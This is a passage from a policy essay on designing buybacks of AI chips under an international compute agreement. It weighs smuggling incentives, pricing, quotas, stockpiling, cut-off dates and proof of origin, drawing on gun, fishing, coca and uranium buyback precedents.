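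Penalties and transport costs make smuggling less profitable. If moving a server costs $50,000 and each seizure also brings a $1 million fine, smuggling stops being profitable when authorities seize 60% of shipments. With a $3 million fine, the threshold falls to 40%. Prison sentences would lower it further for the people who face them, but the organizer of a smuggling ring may live in another country and let others take that risk. Judging by the prosecutions, the actual seizure rate appears to be far below even 40%.

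These figures show that smuggling would be profitable, but not that it would grow. Private buyers already offer similar prices, yet the asking price roughly tripled between April and October. If smugglers could easily have brought in more servers, they would presumably have done so, and the price would have risen less. They also need convincing paperwork, suppliers who will break the rules, and buyers who can pay. A buyback would solve the last problem, because the government would have plenty of money and would accept every genuine server.

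It would also finance further shipments, and the price gap makes that risk much greater. If a program spent $1 billion this way, it would collect 333 servers, and the sellers could buy about 1,800 with the money.

If the program paid $550,000 everywhere, nobody would smuggle a server into China to redeem it, because that price barely covers buying the server. But owners in China would redeem only servers that were broken or that they couldn't sell any other way. Even at the September contract price, they could get almost three times as much from a private buyer.

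Therefore, no price fits within the earlier window for these servers under the conditions of late 2026. The remedies are meant to lower the price owners demand, make shipping more expensive, or provide payment in a form worth more to owners than to traders.

### One price everywhere

A single world price removes the reason to move a chip from one redemption office to another. It is also the easiest rule to explain, and it would prevent national governments from competing for chips by raising their offers.

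A single world buyback price works badly while the same server is worth $550,000 in one country and several times that in another. A high world price would be worse than a high price offered only in China, because people everywhere could buy servers and redeem them without taking them abroad. A low world price would collect chips mainly in countries where export controls have not made them scarce.

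A ban on hidden use in China could narrow the gap. In the earlier example of a hidden B300, a 30% yearly chance of discovery cut its value from $75,000 to $14,000. If a $3 million server lost value in the same proportion, it would be worth about $560,000 to its owner, close to the US price. This assumes that the fine is also several times larger and that the owner cannot sell to someone the government protects. The Chinese government would also have to search for chips that it has so far had little reason to find.

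The other way to narrow the gap is to let more chips into China legally. The price there is high because Chinese companies want servers that the United States forbids them to buy. If an agreement allowed deliveries to monitored facilities in China, companies with legitimate work could rent servers there, and smuggled servers would lose much of their premium. A uniform buyback price might then be enough.

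Many American officials would object that this gives China the computing power that the export controls were meant to deny it. The objection is serious if the agreement is weak or China might leave it. But if inspectors can see what the chips compute, keeping the old controls in full would preserve the price premium that makes smuggling profitable. The two governments could reduce the risk by starting with older chips or a fixed number of servers.

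Even if every country paid the same price, sellers would still have some reason to take chips to another country. They would look for the office with the shortest wait or the least careful inspectors, and local taxes or fees could make the same payment worth more in one country than another.

### Different prices behind controlled borders

If prices must differ between countries, border controls have to make up for the difference. The trader's profit formula from the discussion of pricing gives the highest price a country can safely pay. Suppose a server costs $550,000 abroad and $50,000 to move, and a smuggler who is caught loses the server and pays a $1 million fine.

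| Share of smugglers caught | Highest safe price per server |
|---|---|
| 0% | $600,000 |
| 10% | $778,000 |
| 30% | $1.29 million |
| 50% | $2.2 million |

If authorities caught one smuggler in ten, the program could pay about 40% more than the foreign price. That price might be enough for some owners after a ban, but it is only half the September contract price. Even if authorities caught half of all smugglers, the safe price would be well below what Shenzhen sellers wanted in November.

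The limit also depends on the cheapest foreign source, not the average price abroad. If a data center in Malaysia with no customers sells its servers for $400,000, the highest safe price falls to $611,000, assuming 10% of smugglers are caught. A program would have to watch for forced sales and change its offer quickly when they happen.

Controls would be more effective if the importing country enforced them too. At present, the United States tries to stop chips from leaving, while buyers in China are eager to receive them. A buyback could make enforcement harder if an international fund covered the whole cost, because each imported server would bring foreign money into the country and its government would lose nothing by allowing it in. Requiring governments to pay a large share of each redemption from their own budgets would give them a reason to reject imported chips.

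### Quotas for each country

A program could also fix the number of chips it will buy in each country. This limits the loss if traders manage to bring in chips from other countries. For example, a quota of 1,000 servers at $1 million each caps spending at $1 billion, however many servers cross the border.

If a buyback program has a quota and pays whoever comes first, smugglers could use up the quota before many of the intended owners arrive. A smuggler with a warehouse and a shipping agent can deliver quickly, while a frightened owner may spend months asking a lawyer whether the amnesty is real. Liberia's disarmament program had a similar problem. Commanders who controlled the lists sold places to friends and relatives, and some real fighters never got in.

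The right number is also very uncertain. Liberia's planners were wrong by a factor of almost three. Estimates of the H100s smuggled into China differ by a factor of ten within the MIRI draft alone. China's government might also overstate the country's stock to get a larger quota, or understate it to hide chips it wants to keep.

Officials could start with a quota well below the lowest credible estimate and release it in small batches. They could release more if the first hundred servers turned out to have left the factory years earlier, or stop after losing little if most had left it two months before. Small batches would slow the program, though, and a hidden cluster can do a great deal of computing in a few months.

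### Payments a trader cannot use

The most promising remedy is to pay for chips with computing power instead of cash. That would suit a Chinese company that runs a smuggled server, but not a trader in Singapore who owns one for three weeks and wants cash.

The MIRI draft's option of subsidized electricity in a monitored facility would suit the company, which could keep using its hardware for permitted work without fear of confiscation. The program might spend $100,000 on space and power, while the company kept most of the use of a server that could cost well over $1 million to replace. The chips would be under inspection, as the agreement requires, though they would still be running.

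The right to use a registered server must stay with the company that registered it. If the company could sell that right, traders would bring servers into China, register them and sell them as legal machines for even more than smuggled ones fetch. The program should also accept only servers that were in the country before the announcement, but enforcing this depends on what proof it can demand.

A promise not to resell does little to prevent resale if the profit from breaking it exceeds the penalty. Some Shenzhen contracts forbid the seller to sell a buyer's server to someone else, with a penalty of 30% of the price. In an example from the magazine's broker, a seller agrees to deliver a server for 7 million yuan, but the market price is 13 million by the time it arrives. The seller can pay the 2.1 million yuan penalty, sell to someone else and still make 3.9 million yuan more than by honoring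 the contract. The penalty would have to exceed 6 million yuan, about 86% of the contract price, to make this unprofitable.

Payment in kind can also attract outsiders and change hands, as it did in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Human Rights Watch found that some fighters crossed into Liberia partly for a second chance at job training. In Sierra Leone, one man who had signed up for a computer course found that his commander had given his number to somebody else. Computing time would be even easier to pass on, because the new user could be anywhere. But a monitored facility can check who is logging in and what they are running, while the training programs had no good way to make such checks.

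Some owners will have no permitted work to do, or will want to get rid of a server they should never have bought. They would need cash, which the program could pay in stages. Côte d'Ivoire planned to give each fighter a quarter of the $900 at first, another quarter 45 days later and the rest five months after that. If a chip program paid $1 million for a server on the same schedule, the seller would first receive $250,000, less than half the price of a replacement in the United States. Investigators would also have more than six months before the largest payment to check whether the server had recently crossed a border.

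Delayed payment also hurts honest owners, especially those with debts, but it hurts smugglers more because they could otherwise use the money to finance a new shipment every month or two. An owner who distrusts the government may still refuse the offer, because a promise of $750,000 later is worth little to someone who expects to be arrested first. To reassure such owners, an independent bank outside the country could hold the remaining money under a written rule that officials can keep it only if they show that the server arrived after the announcement.

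## Preventing stockpiling before and during the program

A company can exploit a buyback by buying chips early and keeping them until the program opens, without making or smuggling any. Even a modest offer encourages this, because buyers who expect it have less to lose on each chip.

### How a future offer makes chips cheaper to own

Suppose a chip costs $40,000 today and is equally likely to sell for $30,000 or $10,000 in two years. Its expected resale price is $20,000, so the expected cost of owning it for those two years is also $20,000, ignoring interest and any income from using it.

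Suppose a government promises to pay $25,000 for any such chip in two years. The owner will ignore the offer if the market price is then $30,000, but redeem the chip if the price is $10,000. The expected end value rises to $27,500, and the expected cost of owning the chip falls by 37.5% to $12,500.

Traders call this kind of right a put option, because the owner may sell at the fixed price but doesn't have to. It is worth something even when the fixed price looks low. A promise of $15,000 for a chip expected to be worth $20,000 would still cut the cost of owning it by 12.5%. A doubtful promise also has value. If buyers see a one-in-five chance that the $25,000 program will happen, and that chance is unrelated to the chip's price, the option is worth $1,500 to them instead of $7,500.

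A buyback would probably coincide with a fall in the value of chips, because the treaty that creates it would also make chips harder to use and sell. Owners would then be paid just when they needed the money. Talk of a treaty might otherwise make companies nervous about buying chips, but an expected buyback insures them against that loss in value.

Expectations of a buyback could greatly increase chip sales across the whole market. A guaranteed gain of $7,500 on a $40,000 chip works like a subsidy of 18.75%. With the elasticities used earlier (*e* = 2 for supply and *d* = 0.5 for demand), sales rise by 18.75% × *e* × *d* / (*e* + *d*), or 7.5%. If a million chips a year reach buyers, that is 150,000 extra chips over two years of negotiations. A program that then collected 100,000 would leave more chips in the world than if nobody had proposed it. If buyers thought the program had only a one-in-five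 chance of happening, there would be 30,000 extra chips. If factories could not raise output, the extra demand would only raise the price.

### When a gun buyback adds guns

Economists have asked the same question about firearms, most directly in Mullin's *Will gun buyback programs increase the quantity of guns?* (2001). Under the standard economics of durable goods, the answer depends on what owners expect and whether they can buy replacements.

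Take a town where a new gun costs $400 and sells for $100 after five years, so owning one for five years costs $300. Suppose 1,000 residents think having a gun is worth at least that much. The police then make a surprise offer of $200 for old guns. Many owners accept, since the offer is twice the market price. But they still think having a gun is worth the $300 cost, so they buy new ones and the number of guns recovers.

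If residents come to expect the $200 offer every five years, owning a gun costs them only $200. Perhaps 1,200 people would want one at that cost. The town would then have 200 more guns than before, and the police would collect more at each buyback than they would have from the original owners.

| What owners expect | Can they buy replacements? | Effect on the number of guns |
|---|---|---|
| No buyback | Yes, at the old price | Falls, then recovers |
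| No buyback | No | Falls by the number bought |
| One buyback | Yes | Rises beforehand, then returns to the old level |
| Repeated buybacks | Yes | Stays higher |
| One or more buybacks | No, and none were for sale beforehand | Falls by the number bought |

Marginal Revolution's *Gun Buyback Misfires* (2008), a blog post about a buyback in Oakland, California, compares the program to a dealer's guarantee to buy back any worn-out gun for $25. The post assumes that Oakland's residents can get as many guns as they want at the going price. That assumption is reasonable for one city, but much less so for the world supply of the most advanced chips.

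The guarantee also has to be large enough to affect whether people buy. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Ferrazares and colleagues say that repeated buybacks may permanently lower the cost of owning a gun. But a $50 payment ten years from now is worth about $31 today at 5% interest, or 8% of the price of a $400 gun, which would persuade few people to buy one.

A dominant manufacturer may respond to a buyback differently than a competitive market would. *Gun Buybacks and Firm Behavior* (Goering 2011) models a single company selling a gun that lasts for two periods, with a buyback that everyone foresees. The buyback leaves the future number of guns unchanged if the company can make binding promises to its early customers about later sales, and otherwise reduces it by half the number the government buys. Nvidia is closer to Goering's manufacturer than any gunmaker is, though it has competitors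 and depends on TSMC's capacity.

### Fishing boats built for the buyout

Governments often buy fishing boats to shrink a fleet that has grown too large. In *Fishing Capacity and Resource Management Objectives*, a paper published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Munro and Clark work through an example of what happens when owners expect the buyback.

Regulators limit the total catch to 10,000 tons a year. A boat costs $500,000 and catches one ton a day for up to 200 days a year, so 50 boats are enough. Each ton earns $500 after running costs, so the fleet earns $5 million a year. At 10% interest, that income is worth $55 million if it continues forever. Anyone may enter, so people keep buying boats until the fleet costs as much as that income is worth, which happens at 110 boats.

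Ten years later, the government decides to cut the fleet to 50 and let nobody else in. Each remaining boat's share would then be worth $1.1 million, so the government has to offer at least that much per boat. If the offer comes as a surprise, the government buys 60 boats.

If boat owners expect a buyback offer, they factor it in when deciding whether to buy. A payment of $1.1 million in ten years is worth about $424,000 today, which covers most of the price of a boat. Munro and Clark calculate that people would then buy 476 boats. The money wasted on unnecessary boats rises from $30 million to $213 million.

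The government would then have to buy 426 boats for about $469 million, in a fishery whose annual catch sells for $10 million. No government would agree to that, and owners would presumably realize it long before the fleet reached 476. The example also assumes that owners have perfect foresight and that boats never wear out. It shows how an expected payment changes the decision to buy, but it does not predict the size of the effect.

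The government pays $1.1 million for a $500,000 boat because the limit on entry makes the remaining boats more profitable. Similarly, if an agreement restricted new chips but let registered owners keep running theirs, the registered chips could become more valuable, and their owners would ask for a higher buyback price.

*Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* (Clark, Munro and Sumaila, 2005) builds on the complaint that new boats gradually replace the ones a government buys. It is also theoretical, so it doesn't measure how many boats owners bought because they expected a payment. There is some evidence that fishing businesses respond to such expectations. In Norway, boat owners dropped an early plan to finance a buyback themselves after learning that the government was prepared to use public money.

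### Coca planted after a press release

The best measurements come from Colombia. On May 16, 2014, negotiators for the government and the FARC guerrillas announced a new program that would help coca farmers switch to legal crops once the two sides had signed a final peace agreement. In the press release, they promised better "material" conditions for poor communities that lived from coca, and many farmers took this to mean cash.

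Colombia's coca crop grew from about 48,000 hectares in 2013 to 171,000 in 2017. *The Rise and Persistence of Illegal Crops* (Mejía, Prem and Vargas, 2019) tested whether the announcement contributed to this growth by comparing municipalities where coca grows well with those where it grows badly. It used the UN's yearly satellite estimates of the area planted, and its measure of suitability combined altitude, soil and rainfall with yields reported by 1,678 farmers.

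Coca planting had followed similar trends in the two kinds of municipality before the announcement, but afterwards it rose much more where coca grows well. A municipality one standard deviation above average in suitability gained an extra 0.30 hectares of coca per 1,000 hectares of land, slightly more than the average municipality had before 2014.

The study also estimated each municipality's chance of being included in the program, using only poverty and past coca cultivation, which farmers could have known about in 2014. Planting rose more where that chance was higher. The effect was strongest in places that were both well suited to growing coca and likely to receive benefits.

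Many officials instead blamed the boom on the government's 2015 ban on spraying coca from the air. Mejía and colleagues find that neither the ban nor FARC control of some areas before the announcement explains their results. Juan Manuel Santos, who was president at the time, later told Colombia's Constitutional Court that the announcement had created a "perverse" incentive.

In *Incentives war*, Gelvez and Angarita Serrano (2024) estimate that the announcement of the substitution program that followed the signing of the peace agreement added 791 hectares of coca per affected municipality and 40,341 hectares in total. The total was about 53% of the increase in the following year. According to Worldcrunch, a news magazine, the policy raised coca production even after accounting for the fields that farmers gave up.

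Farmers could sell coca leaf while they waited for the payment, so planting was fairly low-risk. A company that rents out chips until a buyback opens is in a similar position. But a data center costs much more than a coca field, and the company has to wait for TSMC to make the chips.

The increase was much smaller where there were national parks and other protected areas. Mejía and colleagues suggest that this was because the government monitored those areas more closely. This is a reason to expect less chip stockpiling where authorities already track deliveries.

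### Afghan poppy in 2002

Compensation for Afghan opium farmers is a weaker example, though people often describe it as a similar failure. In April 2002, Britain began a $30 million campaign called Operation Drown, which offered farmers $1,750 for each hectare of poppy destroyed. According to SIGAR, the US government's inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, some people accused farmers of growing poppy to get the payment.

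The payment can't explain much of the 2002 crop, which was nearly ready to harvest when the campaign started. It could have encouraged planting for 2003, as a former Afghan deputy minister argued. But farmers had other strong reasons to plant. The Taliban's ban had cut cultivation from 82,000 hectares in 2000 to 8,000 in 2001, and the price of opium had risen from about $100 to $500 a kilogram by July 2001. Many farmers also had debts they had expected to repay in opium. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of the compensation from these other reasons.

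Stronger evidence suggests that the program bought less than it paid for. Britain reported destroying 16,500 hectares, which would have cost almost the entire budget at the promised rate. Others doubted the figure, and some farmers reportedly collected the opium before the eradication teams arrived. Some farmers said they were never paid. Dawn reported that only about a quarter of the crop was destroyed.

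### Whether hoarding chips would pay

A chip buyback is unlikely to surprise anyone. Governments would have to negotiate the agreement, and legislatures would have to approve the money. The MIRI draft already mentions buying chips, and Plan A describes a scenario with an agreement in 2029, three years after its publication. Large buyers also plan far ahead because a B300 takes 26 to 40 weeks to arrive.

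But chips lose value while their owners wait. Let *M* be the price of a chip today, *d* the yearly fall in its price, *r* the yearly interest rate and *T* the years in storage. (In this calculation *d* is not the demand elasticity.) If the program opens with probability *p* and the owner otherwise sells on the market, storing the chip pays only if the redemption price is above:

(*M* × (1 + *r*)^*T* − (1 − *p*) × *M* × (1 − *d*)^*T*) / *p*

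The table applies this to a B300 bought for $68,000, with prices falling by 30% a year and interest at 10%. It leaves out storage costs.

| Time in storage | Program certain | 50% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $71,300 | $85,700 | $114,600 |
| 1 year | $74,800 | $102,000 | $156,400 |
| 2 years | $82,300 | $131,200 | $229,200 |

If a hidden B300 is worth $28,000 under a ban, the value given earlier, the redemption price should probably be far below any of these. At that price, nobody would buy a new B300 just to store it. Hoarding becomes attractive if owners expect to be paid the original cost or something like the Shenzhen price.

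An owner who leaves a new chip idle also gives up rental income, which in the earlier example was about $40,000 after costs for a B300 in its first year. An owner with electricity and customers would rent the chip out and redeem it later, so an expected buyback is more likely to encourage companies to expand the fleets they use than to store unused chips. The extra chips would look like ordinary business growth, which makes them harder to recognize as stockpiling.

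Old chips are different because they cost so little to keep. Suppose a company can sell an obsolete chip for $500 now, or store it for a year at a cost of $50 and then sell it for $400. If a buyback might pay $3,000 at that point, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of the program is above about 5.8%, or one in seventeen. These figures are invented, but they show why a rumor of a buyback could be enough to make companies keep old servers they would otherwise scrap.

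A store of obsolete chips is a smaller danger than a new cluster of B300s, but the program would still pay for chips that would otherwise have been scrapped, and someone could put them back into use in the meantime. A low price for old models would prevent most of this stockpiling. If the program paid $600 instead of $3,000, the company in the example would gain nothing by holding the chip, even if it were certain that the program would open. It would end the year with $550 whether it waited or sold the chip immediately.

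### Announcing the cut-off before the offer

The easiest protection against stockpiling is to announce early which chips will never qualify. On the first day of formal talks, governments could declare that no future program will pay for a chip delivered after that date. They could do this before setting a budget or a price, or even deciding to hold a buyback. If buyers believed the declaration, they would not expect to be able to sell later purchases to a buyback program.

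Colombia's negotiators announced the benefits years before the program existed. The UN had been mapping the country's coca every year since 1999, so the negotiators could have said that only fields on the 2013 map would qualify. Farmers would then have had much less reason to plant new ones.

News of the talks may leak, so the cut-off should fall somewhat before the announcement. The refrigerant program, by contrast, counted production after its announcement.

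A cut-off date too far in the past would exclude many of the chips the program is meant to collect. If chip sales had doubled every year for a long time, half of all chips ever sold would be less than a year old, and three-quarters less than two years old. A cut-off two years in the past would then exclude most of the stock, including the most powerful models. A date a few months before the talks seems a reasonable compromise if officials can tell when each chip was delivered.

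The rule should depend on the delivery date, not the order date. Otherwise a company could reserve thousands of chips at the first rumor and decide later whether to take them. Some companies will still be waiting for genuine orders they placed before the talks. Governments could help them cancel, or require the chips to go to monitored facilities.

Owners of excluded chips would still need a reason to come forward. The program could offer them protection from prosecution or space in a monitored facility, without paying for the hardware. Some would refuse, which is a drawback of the cut-off date and will tempt officials to move it.

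### Why governments struggle to pay only once

Economists call it a time consistency problem when a government wants people to expect one policy but will later want to carry out another. Calel's model of the refrigerant plants gives an example, and stockpiled chips would put officials in the same position.

In Colombia, the government's negotiators recognized the problem and tried to correct it. According to Mejía and colleagues, they opposed cash payments for the rest of the talks, and the final agreement did not mention individual payments. But the government then launched a program that paid coca growers in cash, so farmers who had trusted the first announcement and ignored the later denials were right.

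Britain did better in Afghanistan, where it refused to repeat its payments to farmers. When planting rose again in late 2002, President Hamid Karzai asked for more support for eradication. Britain replied that the payments had been a one-time measure and pursued plans for an eradication force instead. Critics were already attacking the first campaign, which gave Britain good reason to refuse. A chip buyback that seemed to have worked would probably face more pressure for a second round.

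Repeated programs also change what lenders expect. Munro and Clark cite research on the European Union's fishing buyouts showing that fishers and their banks learned to anticipate the buyouts. A lender that expects a chip buyback can treat the redemption price as part of the security for a loan, which makes it easier to borrow to buy more chips.

Owners may also hold chips back during a program if they expect a second round to pay more. Suppose the program pays $20,000 for a hidden chip, and the owner thinks a second round in a year might pay $30,000. If there is no second round, the chip will be worth $10,000 by then. With interest at 10%, an owner whose chip sits idle gains by waiting only if the chance of the better offer is above 60%. If the chip earns $5,000 in the meantime, after allowing for the risk of a fine, the threshold falls to 35%. For the same reason, traders could buy up hidden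 chips to hold for the next round.

A price guarantee could discourage owners from waiting. If the program raised its price for a chip model, it would have to pay the difference to everyone who had already surrendered one, so owners would gain nothing by holding out for a better offer. The guarantee would also make officials more reluctant to raise the price for holdouts. If they had already bought 10,000 chips at $28,000 each, raising the price to $38,000 would require paying those earlier sellers another $100 million.

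The disadvantage is that officials might set the first price too low, as the CIA seems to have done with its early offers for Stingers, and correcting the mistake would be expensive. A trial with a few hundred chips could help them find a workable price before the guarantee took effect.

An agreement could also make a second round harder by requiring its members' unanimous consent, or by returning unspent money to their treasuries on a fixed date. Neither would stop governments determined to pay, but a trader hoarding chips would have to bet on several of them changing their minds.

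Separating the payment from the amnesty would also help. The payment could end after a year, while anyone who surrendered a chip later would still be protected from prosecution. Officials could then accept late chips without paying for them, and would be under less pressure to reopen the program whenever someone found another stockpile.

### Falling prices, bonuses and purchase limits

A redemption price that falls each month does little on its own to stop people from buying chips before the program opens, because they can redeem them all in the first month.

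To discourage earlier purchases, the maximum price could start falling on the first day of talks. If it began at $68,000 for a B300 and fell by 3% a month, it would be about $32,700 after two years, which is close to what the market price would be if it fell by 30% a year. At 4.5% a month, the maximum would be about $22,500. Delays in the negotiations would then reduce the reward for hoarding. The cap at the current market price would still apply.

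Fisheries economists have considered giving each boat owner a tradable share of the catch, so that buying more boats would not increase the owner's catch. Clark, Munro and colleagues conclude in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative* that such shares may not fully solve the problem of anticipated buybacks, and suggest combining them with taxes.

A tax could also offset the put option on chips. In the opening example, a tax of $7,500 on each chip bought during negotiations would cancel the benefit of the promised $25,000. To set the tax, officials would have to guess how likely buyers thought the program was, and too high a tax would penalize companies with no interest in redemption. A credible cut-off date achieves the same result without the guess, so the tax is mainly useful if governments can't convince buyers that the date will hold.

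**An early registration bonus** would give owners a higher redemption price if they registered their chips before the program opened. For example, the program might pay $28,000 for a chip registered within 60 days and $25,000 for one registered later. This would show officials how many chips to expect and make it harder for owners to add new ones to their claims. It could also encourage owners of small clusters to register sooner, since the MIRI draft would otherwise give them up to two years.

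The bonus should apply only to chips delivered before the cut-off, or it will give people another reason to buy chips. It also should not depend on how heavily the owner uses the chips. In fisheries, a buyout aimed at the most active boats can lead others to fish harder to qualify. Chip owners could as easily switch on old servers and run pointless calculations. Owners of smuggled chips will also want legal protection before they register.

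**Purchase limits during negotiations** would directly restrict how many chips people can accumulate. Governments could limit each company to roughly what it bought in the same months of the previous year, and apply the limit through Nvidia and the few other large suppliers. This would be unfair to new and fast-growing companies, and some buyers would order through subsidiaries to get around the limit. Governments could instead allow larger purchases if the chips went to sites that inspectors could enter once an agreement took effect.

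The limits would have to begin on the day governments announced them. In 2022, Oregon voters approved Measure 114, a set of gun restrictions that court challenges then kept from taking effect. Oregon State University's *Study finds a massive wave of gun purchases* describes a surge in sales both before and after the vote. Nobody was offering to buy the guns back, so the prospect of restrictions was apparently enough to drive sales up. Chip buyers could react the same way to treaty talks, so a rise in orders would not prove that people were hoarding chips for redemption.

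Purchase limits also restrain buyers whom the other measures don't affect, such as a government that stockpiles chips to keep the computing power and so doesn't care about the redemption price or the cut-off date. Limiting its purchases would require agreement among the countries still negotiating, each of which may suspect the others of buying in secret. A temporary limit on deliveries, checked at the chip factories, might therefore be one of the first things they negotiate.

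## Choosing eligibility rules and proof of origin

A cut-off date works only if officials can tell when and where a seller got a chip. Invoices, customs forms and registration records would let them reject most chips that people made, imported or bought to collect the payment. But people who bought smuggled chips usually lack these documents, and those are the chips an agreement most needs to collect. If a program requires proof of origin, it will therefore collect mainly from owners the authorities could have found anyway. Without that requirement, it may end up paying anyone who can get chips to sell.

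Most governments that have run buybacks chose to demand some proof.

### Cars with a year of papers

In the summer of 2009, the US government paid people $3,500 or $4,500 toward a new car if they traded in an old one with poor fuel economy. Many of the old cars were worth much less, so people could have profited by buying wrecks and trading them in. To prevent this, the program accepted only cars that could still be driven and that the same owner had registered and insured for the whole previous year.

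The ownership rule was hard to cheat because it required a year of ownership. Congress passed the law in June and the program closed in late August, so someone who bought an old car on hearing of the law could not qualify in time. The proof also came from two independent sources, a state registration office and an insurance company.

The same rule would be weaker in a chip program that stayed open for three years. A trader could buy chips in the first month, rent them out for a year and redeem them in the thirteenth. A fixed cutoff date prevents this, because chips bought after it never become eligible. Chips also lack the registration records that cars have, since most owners have never had to register an accelerator.

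### New Zealand's price list

New Zealand's government knew much less about the guns it was buying. After a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in March 2019, it banned most semi-automatic guns and paid owners to hand them in. Police published a price for each model and paid 95% of it for a gun in nearly new condition, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition.

The scheme also paid for parts and set no limit on the number of items, NZ Herald reported. This was fairly safe because the ban had already stopped legal sales. Dealers faced stricter terms. They had to show that they had tried to return their stock to suppliers before they could be paid, and they received only what the guns had cost them, not the market value. The scheme did not cover lost business.

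Paying dealers only their costs would also suit a chip program, since it leaves them no profit on stock they bought for redemption. But sending chips back to the supplier would achieve little because the supplier could resell them, so returned chips would have to go into monitored facilities.

The country's Auditor-General later reviewed the scheme. By February 2020, police had collected 61,332 guns or had gunsmiths modify them to comply with the law, according to NZ Herald. No agency knew how many prohibited guns there had been, but police had estimated between 50,000 and 240,000, according to an opposition party's statement published by Scoop. The scheme may therefore have dealt with anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of the prohibited guns.

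According to the same statement, customs and police recorded gun imports in different ways, and police never reconciled the two sets of records. This criticism is partisan, but a chip program could easily have the same problem. Officials should compare manufacturers' sales records with customs data before the program opens, while they can still use the result to set a budget and look for missing chips.

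The audit concluded that police had managed the scheme well. It also found that they needed better information about firearms and the scheme's effect on safety, which New Zealand Police acknowledge. Administration cost up to NZ$35 million instead of the expected NZ$18 million, but the audit found no wasteful spending, according to 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police* (2020). NZ$35 million is about NZ$570 per gun. A chip program could afford to spend several times as much on checking each item because its payments would be much larger.

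### Australia after the Bondi attack

In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Australia responded with stricter gun laws and a national buyback, which opened in New South Wales on November 2, 2026. The state will limit recreational hunters to four guns and most farmers and sport shooters to ten, and it pays owners for guns they can no longer keep.

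NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW* describes a procedure in which owners check that the state's online records list their guns correctly, apply for a case number and book an appointment at a police station. They receive payment within ten days after police verify the surrender. Prices run from A$450 for an air rifle to A$1,000 for a revolver. Owners can also claim A$150 for ammunition once, but only along with an eligible gun. Liberia's disarmament program, by contrast, admitted people who brought only ammunition.

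Australia's gun buyback pays only for lawfully held guns. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *National Gun Buyback Scheme*, someone with an illegal gun can surrender it under a permanent amnesty but gets no money. Such an amnesty can still bring in many guns. Australians handed in about 57,000 during a three-month amnesty in 2017. An unpaid amnesty would probably attract fewer chip owners, because a smuggled chip may be earning thousands of dollars a month, while an unused rifle earns nothing.

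In the buyback's first month, owners in New South Wales surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Together these are about 4% of the 274,000 guns that the state says its new rules could affect. It is too early to call this a poor result. The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) notes that only six police stations accepted guns in November, and the scheme should run for a year. Some owners also have good reason to wait, because a separate scheme for guns worth at least A$3,000 will pay up to A$10,000 from early 2027.

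Only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory have joined the scheme. The other states and territories have run their own schemes or refused to hold one.

*None of them* (Perez, 2026) reports that the New South Wales police minister, Yasmin Catley, conceded in a radio interview that she believed none of the surrendered guns would have been used in crime. The interviewer asked what the buyback was for. The state government's best answer is that criminals get most of their illegal guns by stealing legal ones, and thieves take more than one a day in the state. One of the Bondi gunmen also legally owned six guns.

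A documented chip could also be stolen or secretly sold and end up in a hidden cluster. But if inspectors already visit the building where it runs, they should notice it is missing. So buying documented chips helps an agreement with good inspections less than buying registered guns helps public safety, unless the purpose is to compensate the owners.

### A rule for dealers in Western Australia

Western Australia ran its own gun buybacks before the Bondi attack, including one for dealers that opened in November 2024. Under the Western Australian Government's *Voluntary Firearm Buyback Scheme 3.0*, guns already in a dealer's stock qualified only if the dealer's license listed them before the opening date. Dealers could also redeem guns they bought during the program if the previous owner held a state license and the gun had been licensed in the state before the program opened. They had to hand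 in complete guns, not parts.

Western Australia's requirement for earlier licensing made eligibility depend on the gun as well as the seller. A gun could change hands during the buyback, but the sale did not make an ineligible gun eligible. Côte d'Ivoire's list of fighters would have let anyone on it redeem a rifle from anywhere. A chip program should follow Western Australia and list eligible chips as well as eligible owners.

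A later round of Western Australia's buyback paid 44% less for guns that owners had first licensed more than six years earlier, according to the Western Australian Government's *Voluntary Buyback Scheme*. A chip program could use the date of first sale to pay less for older hardware. Sellers would then have a reason to claim a later date, so officials should get the date from the manufacturer.

### Canada's delayed payments

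Canada has banned about 2,500 types of firearm since May 2020 but did not start collecting most individual owners' claims until 2026. By late March, owners had declared 51,000 guns for compensation. The government's target had varied between 136,000 and 155,000, according to *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* (Wilson, 2026), an article for a gun owners' lobby group, so owners had declared about a third of the expected number. A government disclosure lists C$58.4 million in payments to individuals, according to Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*.

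The low number may partly reflect a court challenge to the original ban, since an owner who surrendered a gun now might later learn that the ban was invalid. Bronskill (2026), in *CP NewsAlert*, reports that the Supreme Court agreed in March to hear the challenge, and that in June the government extended its amnesty, which had been due to end on October 30.

In late October, the public safety minister said the compensation program was nearing its end. But the amnesty will continue until 90 days after the court's ruling, according to Dhaliwal (2026), in *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?*. Owners who wait may therefore have to surrender their guns without compensation.

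Ending payments before the amnesty ends, as suggested earlier for chips, encourages early surrenders only if owners believe the ban will last. In Canada, a gun owner who waits might get to keep the gun if the ban is overturned. A chip program would have the same problem if a court or a new government seemed likely to overturn the restrictions.

### Uranium from dismantled weapons

The United States has also bought material whose origin mattered far more than a car's or a rifle's. In 1993 it agreed to buy fuel made from 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium that Russia would take from dismantled nuclear weapons. Russian plants diluted the uranium until it was suitable only for power stations, and the last shipment reached the United States in 2013.

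American monitors regularly visited the Russian plants. They used portable instruments to check that the incoming metal was weapons-grade, meaning about 90% uranium-235. They then watched workers cut the metal into shavings and convert it into other chemical forms. At the plants that diluted the uranium, instruments on the pipes measured its flow rate and enrichment.

These checks showed that weapons-grade uranium went in and reactor fuel came out. But Russia never let the monitors into the plants that dismantled its weapons, so they could not confirm that a particular piece of metal had come from a warhead.

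The price made this gap less dangerous. The United States paid roughly the commercial value of the fuel, and enriching uranium to weapons grade and then diluting it wastes much of the work. A Russian plant that wanted to sell newly enriched uranium would have earned more by making reactor fuel directly.

Chip programs can use the same principle. If the payment is below what it costs anyone to get another eligible chip, officials can accept weak evidence of where a chip came from, because cheating loses money. If the payment is higher, the evidence has to show that the chip was in the right place before the cut-off.

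### What a serial number can prove

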